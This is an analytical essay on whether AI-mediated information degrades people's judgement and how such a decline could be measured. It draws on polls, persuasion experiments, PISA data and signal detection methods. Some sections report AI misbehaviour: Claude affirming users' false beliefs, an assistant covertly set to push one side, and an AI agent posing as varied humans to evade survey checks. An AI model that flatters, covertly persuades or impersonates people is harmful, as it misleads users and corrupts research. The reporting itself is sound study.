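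A 2026 poll of 2,000 adults by the research company Public First suggests that people see AI's effects on themselves differently from its effects on others. Digi24, a Romanian news channel citing *The Times*, reports that 59% agreed to some extent that AI makes people less intelligent, while 14% disagreed. But respondents tended to say that AI had improved their own abilities, including concentrating and writing from scratch.

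If AI made most people less intelligent, most people couldn't be exceptions. But both answers could be true if respondents rated themselves on what they can do with a chatbot and other people on what they could do without one. Some may also have been thinking of schoolchildren or very heavy users when rating others.

The poll also found that nearly four in five people thought they could keep up their performance at work or university if AI disappeared tomorrow. Yet 86% said that AI regularly lets them finish tasks that would otherwise have been beyond them. If the same people answered both questions, at least six in ten gave both answers, which are hard to reconcile. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, compares these people to participants in an experiment who, after using a rake to move counters across a table, consistently overestimated how far they could reach with their bare hands.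 She thinks chatbots make people feel that their minds are working well, partly because the answers come in easily digested pieces.

In their month-long news study, Rani and colleagues found that participants' unaided accuracy did not improve and may have fallen. They also asked participants whether the AI had taught them to recognise false information. Eighteen of the 67 were sceptical at first but later said that it had. One of them complained in the first session that the AI didn't cite its sources, but four weeks later said it had taught them to check a story against several credible outlets.

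Rani and colleagues worry that the 18 people in this group felt more skilled while their performance declined. However, the reported decline is an average across all 67 participants, and these 18 may have done better than the rest. The researchers also collected a confidence rating with every judgement, so a more direct test would be to check whether each person's confidence rose while their own accuracy fell.

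Other participants in the study did notice a change. One admitted being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories. Rani and colleagues classed 14 people as becoming dependent on the AI and eight as becoming more sceptical of it, but they quote this remark as an example of both, so the group sizes are only a rough guide.

Heavy users of AI don't always overrate themselves. Black Enterprise's *Those Most Reliant On AI Show Weaker Confidence In Their Own Thinking* describes a study of 1,923 adults in the US and Canada who used AI for simulated workplace tasks. Those who relied on it heavily, especially if they accepted its output unchanged, were more likely to feel that it was "doing the thinking" for them, and they had less confidence in their own reasoning. People who edited or rejected its suggestions were more confident. Less confident people may accept more suggestions, so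 the study doesn't show that AI lowered anyone's confidence. But it suggests that many people who hand over their thinking know they are doing it.

### Can AI change people's views without their noticing?

An AI writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them, by suggesting words while they work out what to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used an assistant built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly told the assistant to argue for one side. A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it a word at a time. The side the assistant argued for affected both what people wrote and the views they reported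 in a survey afterwards.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a follow-up study of 2,582 people that several of the same researchers published in March 2026. In the first of its two experiments, people wrote about standardised tests in education, some with an AI assistant that favoured the tests. Those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

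Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted toward the AI's side. This group was self-selected, but people who reject every pro-testing suggestion are probably more opposed to testing than average, so their prior opinions are unlikely to explain the shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks in advance and then had them write about one of four subjects, such as fracking or the death penalty. People who saw biased AI suggestions shifted from their earlier opinions towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions didn't shift.

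Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, and many could have been right. If a quarter of people moved by two points and the rest didn't move, the average shift would be half a point, and three-quarters of people would be correct to say they hadn't been influenced. The researchers could check this by comparing each person's answer with how far that person's opinion had moved.

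Participants' opinions of the suggestions are better evidence that they missed something. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers had set the assistant to argue for one side, so most of them failed to notice the bias, whether or not it changed their views.

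The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says that "nothing helped". This casts doubt on the view that people can allow for an influence once they know about it. Perhaps these participants couldn't because they didn't know how far it had already moved them. The voters in Sinclair's experiment, whose warning explained what was wrong with a particular rumour, resisted it much better. As a precaution, Naaman writes down what he thinks before he asks an AI for help.

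Both experiments measured only short-term changes of opinion, which can happen while people's judgement stays intact. An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer to testing judgement. Participants looked at sets of 12 faces and said whether each set was more happy or more sad. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. Working with it also made their own judgements more biased. They might not have suspected this, since they had kept their own answer in most disagreements. However, judging faces is very different from judging news and involves little weighing of evidence.

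### What do people notice in real conversations?

Experiments can't show how often people are misled when they use chatbots for their own purposes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They used AI instead of human readers to check the conversations for "disempowerment", which includes users forming false beliefs and acting against their own values.

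In 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, Claude did something that could severely distort the user's beliefs, such as confirming a delusion. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Claude rarely invented facts in these conversations. More often, it agreed with what the user already believed, and the user then built on that agreement. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Most of these users still seemed to hold the belief when the conversation ended, and some had confronted people or ended relationships because of it.

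Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs. But users gave ratings well below average when they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. The researchers take this as a sign that people's beliefs can become distorted without their noticing.

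That is probably true, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. The researchers identified adopted beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that to a chatbot are likely to give it a thumbs up. They identified misguided actions partly from expressions of regret, and they acknowledge that this explains the low ratings. People who hold a false belief also don't know it is false, whether they got it from a chatbot or another person.

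The ratings are more worrying as an incentive. Developers often use people's approval to train chatbots, so users may be rewarding the conversations that mislead them. The researchers tested a system that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies much.

The share of rated Claude conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Even a real increase wouldn't show that people had become worse at judging, because Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to people in a conversation and point out that it can happen to someone whose abilities are intact.

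### What if nobody remembers how people used to judge?

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described in 1995 how experts can overlook a large loss in their own field. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses against them. The next generation started with smaller stocks and did the same, so nobody measured the whole loss. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. In one of his examples, a colleague's grandfather who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s was annoyed that bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets.

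People's judgement could decline unnoticed in the same way. A teacher who starts work in 2040 and finds that most of her 15-year-old students can't tell a press release from a news report may assume that 15-year-olds never could. Asking a retired colleague wouldn't settle it, because older people have long tended to think the young are getting worse. She would need to know how 15-year-olds did on a similar exercise in 2020.

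A shifting baseline would hide an improvement as easily as a decline. Hardly anyone under 30 is impressed that they can read a minister's full speech within an hour, though their grandparents usually had to rely on a reporter's summary. Pauly's argument therefore explains how a decline could go unnoticed, but it is not evidence that one is happening.

Judgement is also harder to monitor than fish stocks, because a society has to use its judgement to find out whether its judgement has got worse. Suppose a newspaper's reporters make 100 errors a month and its editors catch 80 of them, so 20 reach readers. Ten years later, the reporters make 200 errors a month and the editors still catch 80, so 120 reach readers. The editors' records show no change, because they only count the errors caught. That number depends on both how many errors the reporters make and what share of them the editors catch,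 and the editors can't work out either from the total.

Outsiders would still tell the newspaper about some of its errors. A man it wrongly accuses of fraud will complain, however poor the editors' judgement has become. The editors would find it hardest to notice their decline in stories where nobody is in a position to object, such as reports about distant countries that few readers know.

### Can anyone disprove a decline that nobody notices?

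Critics could fairly be suspicious of the claim that AI-mediated information is gradually worsening people's judgement, because it seems hard to count anything people say about their own judgement as evidence against it. Complaints that it is getting worse sound like confirmation, and if people don't complain, supporters of the claim can say they are unaware of the decline.

A test can reveal a decline that the people affected don't notice. People with glaucoma often lose part of their side vision without noticing, and an optician can detect the loss by flashing small lights and recording which ones they miss. A newspaper's owner could similarly test its editors by secretly planting 50 errors in articles and counting how many they catch.

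Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe a real example, in which physicians got an AI tool that helps them find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In the three months before they had the tool, they found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they used it for some patients but not others, and found adenomas in only 22.4% of those they examined without it. A doctor who examined 50 patients in each period would have found about 14 with adenomas in the first and 11 in the second. She could easily have put that difference down to chance, but the group's records showed the fall.

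The patients in the two periods were different people, so the fall may have another explanation. Cash and colleagues also think that basic cognitive abilities may be more resilient than skills like this one. The claim is still testable, because the rate could have stayed at 28.4%, which would have counted against a loss of skill.

Public silence is not evidence that judgement is declining. If nobody would notice a decline, silence is equally likely with or without one, so it isn't evidence either way. If people would notice a decline half the time, silence is half as likely during a decline as otherwise, so it is evidence against one.

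### The public already worries about AI and thinking

Many Americans already voice concerns about AI. In a Pew survey of just over 5,000 US adults, 53% said AI will make people worse at thinking creatively, according to Futurism. Americans were more divided about problem-solving, with 38% expecting AI to make people worse at it and 29% expecting improvement, Pew Research Center reports. In a poll of 1,004 registered voters covered in Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, 80% were extremely or very concerned that AI is eroding trust in what people see and hear.

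The claim is therefore wrong if it means that nobody suspects a decline. But people can suspect a general decline without noticing their own. Pew Research Center's *Americans more likely to say chatbots help rather than hurt their productivity* (2026) finds that people are more likely to say chatbots help than hurt their own productivity and creativity. This resembles the pattern in the Public First poll, although the two Pew surveys asked different questions, one about chatbots now and the other about AI's future effects. People who think AI is harming everyone else but not them have little reason to change their own behavior.

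Many people are also confident that they can protect themselves. The Fox News poll found that 60% felt able to tell when something is AI-generated, the same share as in June 2025. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults, 56% said they could tell real videos from AI-generated ones, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Neither pollster tested this ability, so the confident majority could be right. The Quinnipiac poll also found that 76% were sceptical of AI's accuracy, while the share who used it for research had risen from 37% to 51% in a year. Those users may be checking the answers, or they may be accepting them despite their doubts.

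Young adults seem especially worried. In the Public First poll, people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to say that AI makes people less intelligent. In another Public First poll, reported in Net.hr's *Životna dob i debljina novčanika odredit će volite li umjetnu inteligenciju*, more than a third of that age group worried that AI would make critical thinking harder. If the baseline had already shifted, people who grew up with AI should be the least concerned, but these polls can't yet test this. Today's 18- to 24-year-olds were between about 14 and 20 when ChatGPT appeared, so they can remember going to school without it, and the children who can't are still too young to be polled.

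## How can a slow decline in judgement be measured?

Researchers have to test people's judgement, because people's own opinions of it can't show whether it has changed. The basic method is to show people some claims known to be true and others known to be false, and record which ones they accept. This is simple to do once, but much harder to repeat for twenty years while keeping the scores comparable.

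### Telling discernment from suspicion

During the Second World War, radar operators had to decide whether a blip on the screen was an aircraft or static. An operator who reported every blip would never miss an aircraft but would raise constant false alarms. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces signal detection theory to studies of these operators. The theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. With news, the first is discernment and the second is response bias.

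The theory assumes that every claim strikes a reader as more or less plausible. True claims seem more plausible on average, but both kinds vary along a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The reader accepts any claim whose plausibility is above some cut-off. Discernment, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

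The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often has a d′ of 0. If readers become stricter, they accept fewer claims of both kinds, but d′ doesn't change because the curves stay where they were. Response bias has its own measure, c, which is minus the average of the two z values and is positive when people lean towards disbelief.

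Suppose a public accepts 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The table shows two ways its answers might change over twenty years. Accuracy is the share of claims people judge correctly on a test with equal numbers of true and false claims.

| Public | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 30% | 75% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
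| Later, more suspicious | 56% | 11% | 72.5% | 1.38 | 0.54 |
| Later, less discerning | 60% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Accuracy falls in both cases, but only the less discerning public has become worse at telling true claims from false ones. The suspicious public can still tell them apart as well as before, but it now demands more before it believes any claim. Subtracting the acceptance rate for false claims from the rate for true claims doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the difference also shrinks for the suspicious public, from 50 points to 45.

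Suspicion can do as much practical harm as a loss of discernment. If 90% of the claims people came across were true, the suspicious public would judge 59% of them correctly and the less discerning public 61%, compared with 79% at the start. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, cite evidence that most people see more true news than false. A study should therefore report both d′ and c, and not treat a stable d′ as proof that judgement has not declined.

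*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) points out that a change in c can mean either that readers have moved their cut-off or that news of every kind has started to look less plausible to them. The formula for d′ also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Researchers can avoid that assumption by asking people to rate each claim on a scale and calculating how often a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. The result is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment.

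### A game that taught suspicion

The distinction has already overturned one conclusion about training people to spot misinformation. In the online game Bad News, which over a million people have played, players build a following by spreading misinformation, which is meant to help them recognise the same tricks in real posts. In early studies, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before it, and the game's designers took this as a sign that it worked.

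Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling true news from false. Players became more likely to call any news item false. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found something similar when they tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these measures lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones. A week later, the effects had disappeared in the United States, the only country where the researchers checked.

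Later reviews disagree with each other. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and concluded that games and videos of this kind improve discernment without making people more suspicious. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that such training made people more suspicious and no more discerning. Stafford leans towards the favourable result but notes that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If those researchers tended to write false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, pooling more of their studies wouldn't correct the bias.

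Some of the suspicion may be an artefact of study design, a possibility raised in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, an expert statement from the American Psychological Association. In one widely used test, six of the eight headlines are false. Someone who works this out has a good reason to judge the headlines more strictly, but only during the test.

Anyone tracking a whole society could repeat the mistake of the early Bad News studies. If years of warnings about deepfakes led people to doubt everything they saw, a test of only false headlines would show a steady improvement in judgement.

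### Why a slow trend is hard to see

Suppose 50% of adults pass a test of judgement this year, and the true share then falls by half a point a year. Every year, pollsters give an equally difficult test to a new random sample of 1,000 adults. Each result has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance typically moves it about three times as much as a year of decline does.

Pollsters can fit a straight line through the results and ask whether it slopes downwards. The standard error of the slope is

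s / √(T(T² − 1)/12)

where s is the standard error of one survey and T is the number of annual surveys. The table gives the approximate chance that the pollsters would find a statistically significant trend.

| Annual surveys | Total fall so far (points) | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 5 | 2 | 17% |
| 7 | 3 | 39% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 82% |

Researchers usually aim for at least an 80% chance of detecting a decline of this size (80% power), which takes about ten surveys here. A series that began in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, would have only four by now. If it showed no significant trend, that would be weak evidence against such a decline, because the result would be only 1.07 times as likely without the decline as with it.

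Larger samples help less than one might expect. With 10,000 people a year, pollsters would still need five surveys. They would also have to keep the test's difficulty constant. If the choice of headlines typically moved each year's result by 2 points, they would need about 14 surveys of 1,000 people, and still about 12 if they could test the entire population.

### What would count as a baseline?

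To measure whether the public's judgement has changed since chatbots, researchers need test results from before them. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) is probably the largest collection, with results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. Pfänder and Altay submitted the paper in October 2023, so most participants probably took the tests before chatbots were common. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of the 303 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. They were also somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news.

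These results describe how people judged news at the time, but they are a poor baseline for measuring a trend. The original studies used different headlines and recruitment methods, and their results varied far more than chance would explain. If AI-mediated news includes social media feeds, the baseline would also have to be much older.

A change in the answer options can look like a change in judgement. Discernment averaged 1.28 standard deviations in studies that used a four-point scale, but about 0.91 in those that asked for a yes or no. A country that switched from the four-point scale to yes-or-no answers in 2030 might therefore record a large decline that year even if people's judgement had not changed. The studies differed in other ways too, so the scale may not explain the whole gap, but it would be safer to keep the same scale throughout.

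### Headlines age and fakes improve

A test that uses the same headlines every year can still become easier or harder. A false report from 2020 that a vaccine was about to be withdrawn would be easier to judge in 2030, when people know the vaccine stayed in use. Other false claims get harder to reject with age. Rani and colleagues describe research on the "illusory truth effect", in which people find a claim more believable because they have come across it before.

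Testing people on new headlines brings a different problem, because more convincing fakes lower scores even if people's ability hasn't changed. In that case, better ways to trace where a report came from might help more than lessons for readers.

The choice of headlines can change the result even within a single study. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* tested 968 Bad News players with two sets of items. People who had played the game rated the false items in one set as clearly less reliable than people who had not yet played did, but the game made no measurable difference with the other set.

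Seabrooke and colleagues examined a similar problem in an earlier study of 1,002 people in India, which had found that the game Bad News moderately improved discernment. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier to judge. Seabrooke's team tested 150 Indians and swapped the two sets for about half of them. Average discernment was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, on the scale where 0.5 is guessing. Even the people who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve, so the order alone can't explain the earlier result. The headlines were also older by the time of the second study.

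The political slant of the test items can also affect the results. Pfänder and Altay found that people told true news from false about equally well whether or not it suited their politics, but were much more suspicious of news that didn't. If one year's test contained more bad news for the governing party, the public's response bias could appear to have changed.

Researchers can limit these problems by repeating half of the items from one year to the next. If scores fell only on the new items, those items were probably harder. Fictional cases would go out of date more slowly than real ones. Researchers could ask people how far a trial of 12 patients supports a claim about an invented drug, and then ask the same about a trial of 12,000. Nobody could have heard of the drug, and the researchers would decide how strong the evidence was, as Hill did in his 2015 experiment. But people may reason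 more carefully about an invented drug in a test than about a real one they read about on their phone.

### Does the test still measure the same thing?

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way at different times or in different groups. A test can lack this property even if its questions, scale and correct answers stay the same.

A blue tick on Twitter used to mean that the company had confirmed who an account belonged to. Later the company sold ticks to subscribers. Suppose a test asks which of two posts is true, and the true one has a tick. Someone who chose it because of the tick in 2019 was using good evidence. Someone who does the same today is relying on a signal that has lost most of its value, but she still gets the point, even though the habit now misleads her elsewhere.

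Scores also depend on effort. In the review of 30 experiments, paying people for correct answers improved their discernment, so some of them must have been able to do better than they did without payment. If people come to find surveys more tedious, their scores could fall for that reason alone. Researchers could check by paying a random half of participants for correct answers every year. A decline only among the unpaid half would suggest that people were trying less hard. That could still be a real problem if they also put less effort into judging the news.

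### The population changes as well

Changes in the makeup of a population, known as composition effects, can lower the average score even if nobody's judgement gets worse. Suppose that 35% of people over 65 pass a test and 55% of younger adults do. If the share of adults over 65 rises from 20% to 30% and each group's pass rate stays the same, the national pass rate falls from 51% to 49%. That drop is as large as four years of the slow decline in the earlier example. A growing number of graduates could hide a real decline in the same way.

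Researchers can correct for this by comparing people of the same age in different years, but those people were also born in different years. A person's score may depend on their age, the year they take the test (the period), and the year they were born (their cohort). More data can't fully separate these three effects, because age is always the test year minus the birth year.

Suppose that over many years, each person's score stays the same throughout adult life, but every new group of 20-year-olds scores half a point lower than the group a year before. One explanation is that children are learning less than earlier children did, while AI has no effect on adults. Another is that AI lowers everyone's score by half a point a year, but adults also gain half a point a year from experience, so their scores stay level. New 20-year-olds haven't had time to gain that experience, so each group starts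 lower. Both explanations predict the same scores for every age in every year.

A sudden change would be easier to interpret. If people of all ages dropped by 5 points in 2027, neither ageing nor year of birth would be a plausible cause. But a gradual decline would be steady by definition, and the data alone cannot show how much of a steady change is due to age, period or cohort. To separate them, researchers need outside knowledge, such as good evidence from before AI about how judgement changes with age.

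### Nobody is left to compare with

Comparing chatbot users with non-users can understate how much AI has contributed to a decline in judgement, because AI may also affect non-users. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still read AI summaries in search results, follow AI-assisted reporting and get advice from friends who use chatbots. If AI lowered the pass rate on a test of judgement by 5 points among users and 4 points among non-users, the comparison would show an effect of only 1 point.

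Heavy users of AI may also have differed from other people before they started using it. Testing people before and after they take up AI helps, but it doesn't always solve this problem. A man whose concentration is failing might start asking a chatbot to explain the news because he can no longer follow long articles. His judgement would probably have declined without the chatbot, but the decline would look like an effect of the chatbot in a before-and-after comparison.

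### When AI answers the survey

Most tests of news judgement take place online, where researchers can't see who is answering. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that could complete surveys by itself. It typed its answers one key at a time, with plausible mistakes, and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

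The agent also adjusted what it appeared to know. Westwood gave it a different identity for each survey and asked it for the capitals of the US states. It got 95.5% right when playing someone with a postgraduate degree, but only 30% when playing someone who hadn't finished high school. Researchers therefore couldn't detect such agents by looking for suspiciously good scores.

A small number of AI responses could hide a real decline. Suppose the share of people who pass a test falls from 50% to 45% over ten years, while the share of responses that come from AI rises from zero to 10%. If 95% of the AI responses pass, the overall pass rate is 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 95% = 50%, the same as ten years earlier. If the AI agents imitated poorly informed people instead, they could make the pass rate fall even if people's judgement had not declined.

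Westwood showed that this could happen, not that it was common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he and others who share his view overstate the danger and confuse different risks. One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. Estimates from 2026 vary mainly with where researchers find their participants:

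- Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests that almost all humans pass and that ordinary AI agents fail. The share of responses that failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed.
- Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for answers that people had written with AI. In surveys of 250 people in total, the share was below 10% on Prolific and above 80% on Mechanical Turk. They found no agents completing surveys by themselves.
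- Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a 13th. Prolific paid for the study and built the detection tool.

Prolific has a commercial interest in low estimates, but Zhang's team and Xu and Malkin also found low rates on its platform. Zhang and colleagues commissioned one agent from a designer who knew all their tests, and they never detected it. But the agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so nobody would have used it to make money. This cost barrier may not last if AI gets cheaper, and it wouldn't stop a government that wanted to distort a poll.

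Participants who consult a chatbot without saying so are a bigger problem for tests of judgement than for most surveys, because these tests are meant to measure what people can do without help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons. But if more people use chatbots to answer each year, an online test will gradually come to measure how good chatbots are instead of people's unaided judgement.

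Removing suspicious responses helps only if the filter works equally well over time. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the detection tests often so that cheats can't prepare for them. This is sensible for a single survey, but in a twenty-year series each change also affects who is left in the sample.

### Testing the same people without help

The most direct way to find out whether individuals' judgement is getting worse is to test the same people repeatedly. Rani's month-long study did this with 67 people, and a national version might follow several thousand for decades. Participants would take the test in person, under supervision and without their phones. They could also do some of it with an AI system, since their unaided judgement might decline even as they do better with help.

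A fixed panel removes composition effects as long as nobody drops out. It is also more precise than drawing a new sample each time, because each person is compared with themselves. Suppose the pass rate falls from 50% to 45% in ten years. If researchers tested 1,000 people at the start and 1,000 different people at the end, they would have about a 61% chance of detecting the fall. If they tested the same 1,000 people both times, and the correlation between a person's two results was 0.5, the chance would be about 88%.

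Panel members may improve with practice or start following the news more closely because they know a test is coming. The people whose judgement is declining fastest may also be the most likely to drop out. Researchers could partly check for these effects by regularly adding new members and comparing them with long-standing members of the same age. They would also need new members because a panel recruited in 2027 would include nobody born later.

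A panel study can show that the same people now do worse than they used to, but not why. Everyone in it gets a year older every year, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of ageing or any other steady change.

### Randomly giving or withholding AI

Random assignment would show whether people's own use of AI affects their judgement. Researchers could pay a random half of a large group to avoid AI for a year and then test everyone's judgement without AI. They could also take a group of people who don't yet use AI and give a random half free access and some training. Chance would decide who used AI more, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

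Not everyone asked to abstain from AI would comply. If 60% did, everyone else kept using AI, and the group asked to abstain scored 3 points higher than the other group, the effect on those who abstained would be about 3 / 0.6 = 5 points, assuming the request made no difference to the people who ignored it.

The size of such an experiment depends heavily on whom it recruits. If a year of AI use lowered the pass rate by half a point, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. But a half-point fall in the national average might come from a 5-point fall among the tenth of adults who use AI most and no change in anyone else. In that case, about 1,600 heavy users in each group would be enough.

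People assigned to give up AI would still read the same newspapers as everyone else, so if those newspapers caught fewer errors because of AI, both groups would suffer equally. The experiment would therefore measure the effect of personal use but miss the effects on institutions. Researchers could capture more of the institutional effects by assigning whole schools or towns to each group, but they would need to recruit many of them. Few people would give up AI for ten years, so the experiment would also miss the longest-term effects.

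### Using gradual product launches

Companies often release a product in some countries before others, so researchers can estimate its effect by comparing those countries. Suppose a company adds AI summaries to its search engine in one country in spring and in a neighbouring country the following winter. Between two tests, one in early spring and one in autumn, the pass rate falls from 52% to 49% in the first country and from 48% to 47% in the second. The estimated effect of the summaries is the difference between the two falls, or 2 percentage points.

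The subtraction removes anything that affected both countries equally, including steady ageing and a shared change in test difficulty. The comparison also captures the effects people have on one another, because friends, teachers and reporters in the first country all get the summaries at the same time.

The estimate is right only if the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the launch. They might have changed by different amounts if the company started with the country where people were already abandoning newspapers, or if that country held a bitter election in the summer. Researchers can look for such differences in several years of earlier results, but those exist only if somebody was already running the test. They would also want more than two countries, since a single local scandal could account for a 2-point difference.

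When an AI product launches in one country before another, comparing the two can reveal effects that appear within months. The comparison ends once the second country also has the product, so an effect that takes twenty years to develop will look the same in both.

### Planting claims of known truth

A newspaper owner who secretly plants 50 errors in a month can also estimate how many real ones the reporters make. Suppose the editors catch 40 of the planted errors and 80 real ones. They caught about 80% of the errors, so the reporters must have made about 100. Suppose the owner plants another 50 in a month ten years later, and the editors catch only 20 of them and 80 real ones. They caught about 40% this time, so the reporters must have made about 200.

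The same method could test how well people notice AI's mistakes, which Rani's study couldn't do. Researchers could have a chatbot answer, say, one question in ten wrongly and record how many of the errors each person caught. They would also need to include surprising answers that were correct, so that people who reject everything unusual wouldn't score well.

Researchers could test how well people catch errors by recruiting volunteers who agree to see some false items in a news app at some point during the year, and correcting each item within a day. They should use volunteers because it would be wrong to release false medical claims to the public to see who believes them. The volunteers would probably be more alert than usual, so their results would overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary life. Researchers could still measure a trend if the volunteers were equally alert every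 year.

Researchers can plant false claims to measure how many errors people miss, which ordinary records can't show. To find out why people miss them, researchers also need random assignment or a staggered launch. The planted claims have to be about as hard to spot as real errors, so researchers would have to write better ones as real fabrications improved.

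## What do the long-running data show, and have similar alarms been wrong before?

Nobody seems to have tested a whole country's news judgement the same way every year for decades. The nearest substitutes are tests of reading, reasoning and political knowledge that governments and pollsters have repeated since long before chatbots. Scores on several of these tests have fallen, but most of the declines began years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

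### Reading at fifteen

Every few years, 15-year-olds in dozens of countries take the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The reading test comes fairly close to measuring judgement. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* explains that pupils have to evaluate and reflect on texts as well as understand them, and that some questions draw on several sources.

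Teenagers' average reading scores peaked in 2012. Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the fall since then at 35 points, from 501 to 466 in 2025. Students of this age gain about 20 points in a year of school, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, so the fall equals more than a year of school.

The OECD's foreword to the results says that the most troubling decline is in skills such as evaluating information, which matter most "in the AI age". Much of that decline came before students had chatbots. Between 2018 and 2022, students' scores fell most on questions that asked them to evaluate and reflect, and least on questions that asked for a single fact. From 2018 to 2025, the losses were more even across question types, so the decline after 2022 was probably less concentrated in evaluation than the earlier one.

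Some of the fall may come from students trying less hard. They reported less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022, and the share who rushed through simple statements and got them wrong rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11%. (The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* gives 9% for 2025.) The OECD found that changes in the student population don't explain the overall decline. It suggests several causes, including more disruption in class, more absence, less reading for pleasure and more time on screens. It doesn't list chatbots among them, although 46% of students in OECD countries use one at least weekly to help them learn.

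The pandemic isn't a simple explanation either. Reading scores fell by about 21 points in Sweden, which kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, and didn't change significantly in Costa Rica, which closed them for around 20 weeks.

Between 2022 and 2025, the scores of students from better-off families fell by 20 points, while those of disadvantaged students fell by only 4. AI could produce this pattern if better-off students used chatbots more to avoid reading. Another possible explanation is that better-off students may have read more to begin with, so they had more of a reading habit to lose.

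### Did the decline speed up after ChatGPT?

Chatbots can't have started a decline that began in 2012, but they could have sped it up. PISA allows a rough check because almost all students took the 2022 test before ChatGPT came out. The OECD reports that reading scores have fallen 28 points since 2015, 25 since 2018 and 14 since 2022. That means they fell 3 points from 2015 to 2018, 11 from 2018 to 2022, and 14 since then.

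| Period | Change in reading score | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | −3 | −1.0 |
| 2018–2022 | −11 | −2.8 |
| 2022–2025 | −14 | −4.7 |

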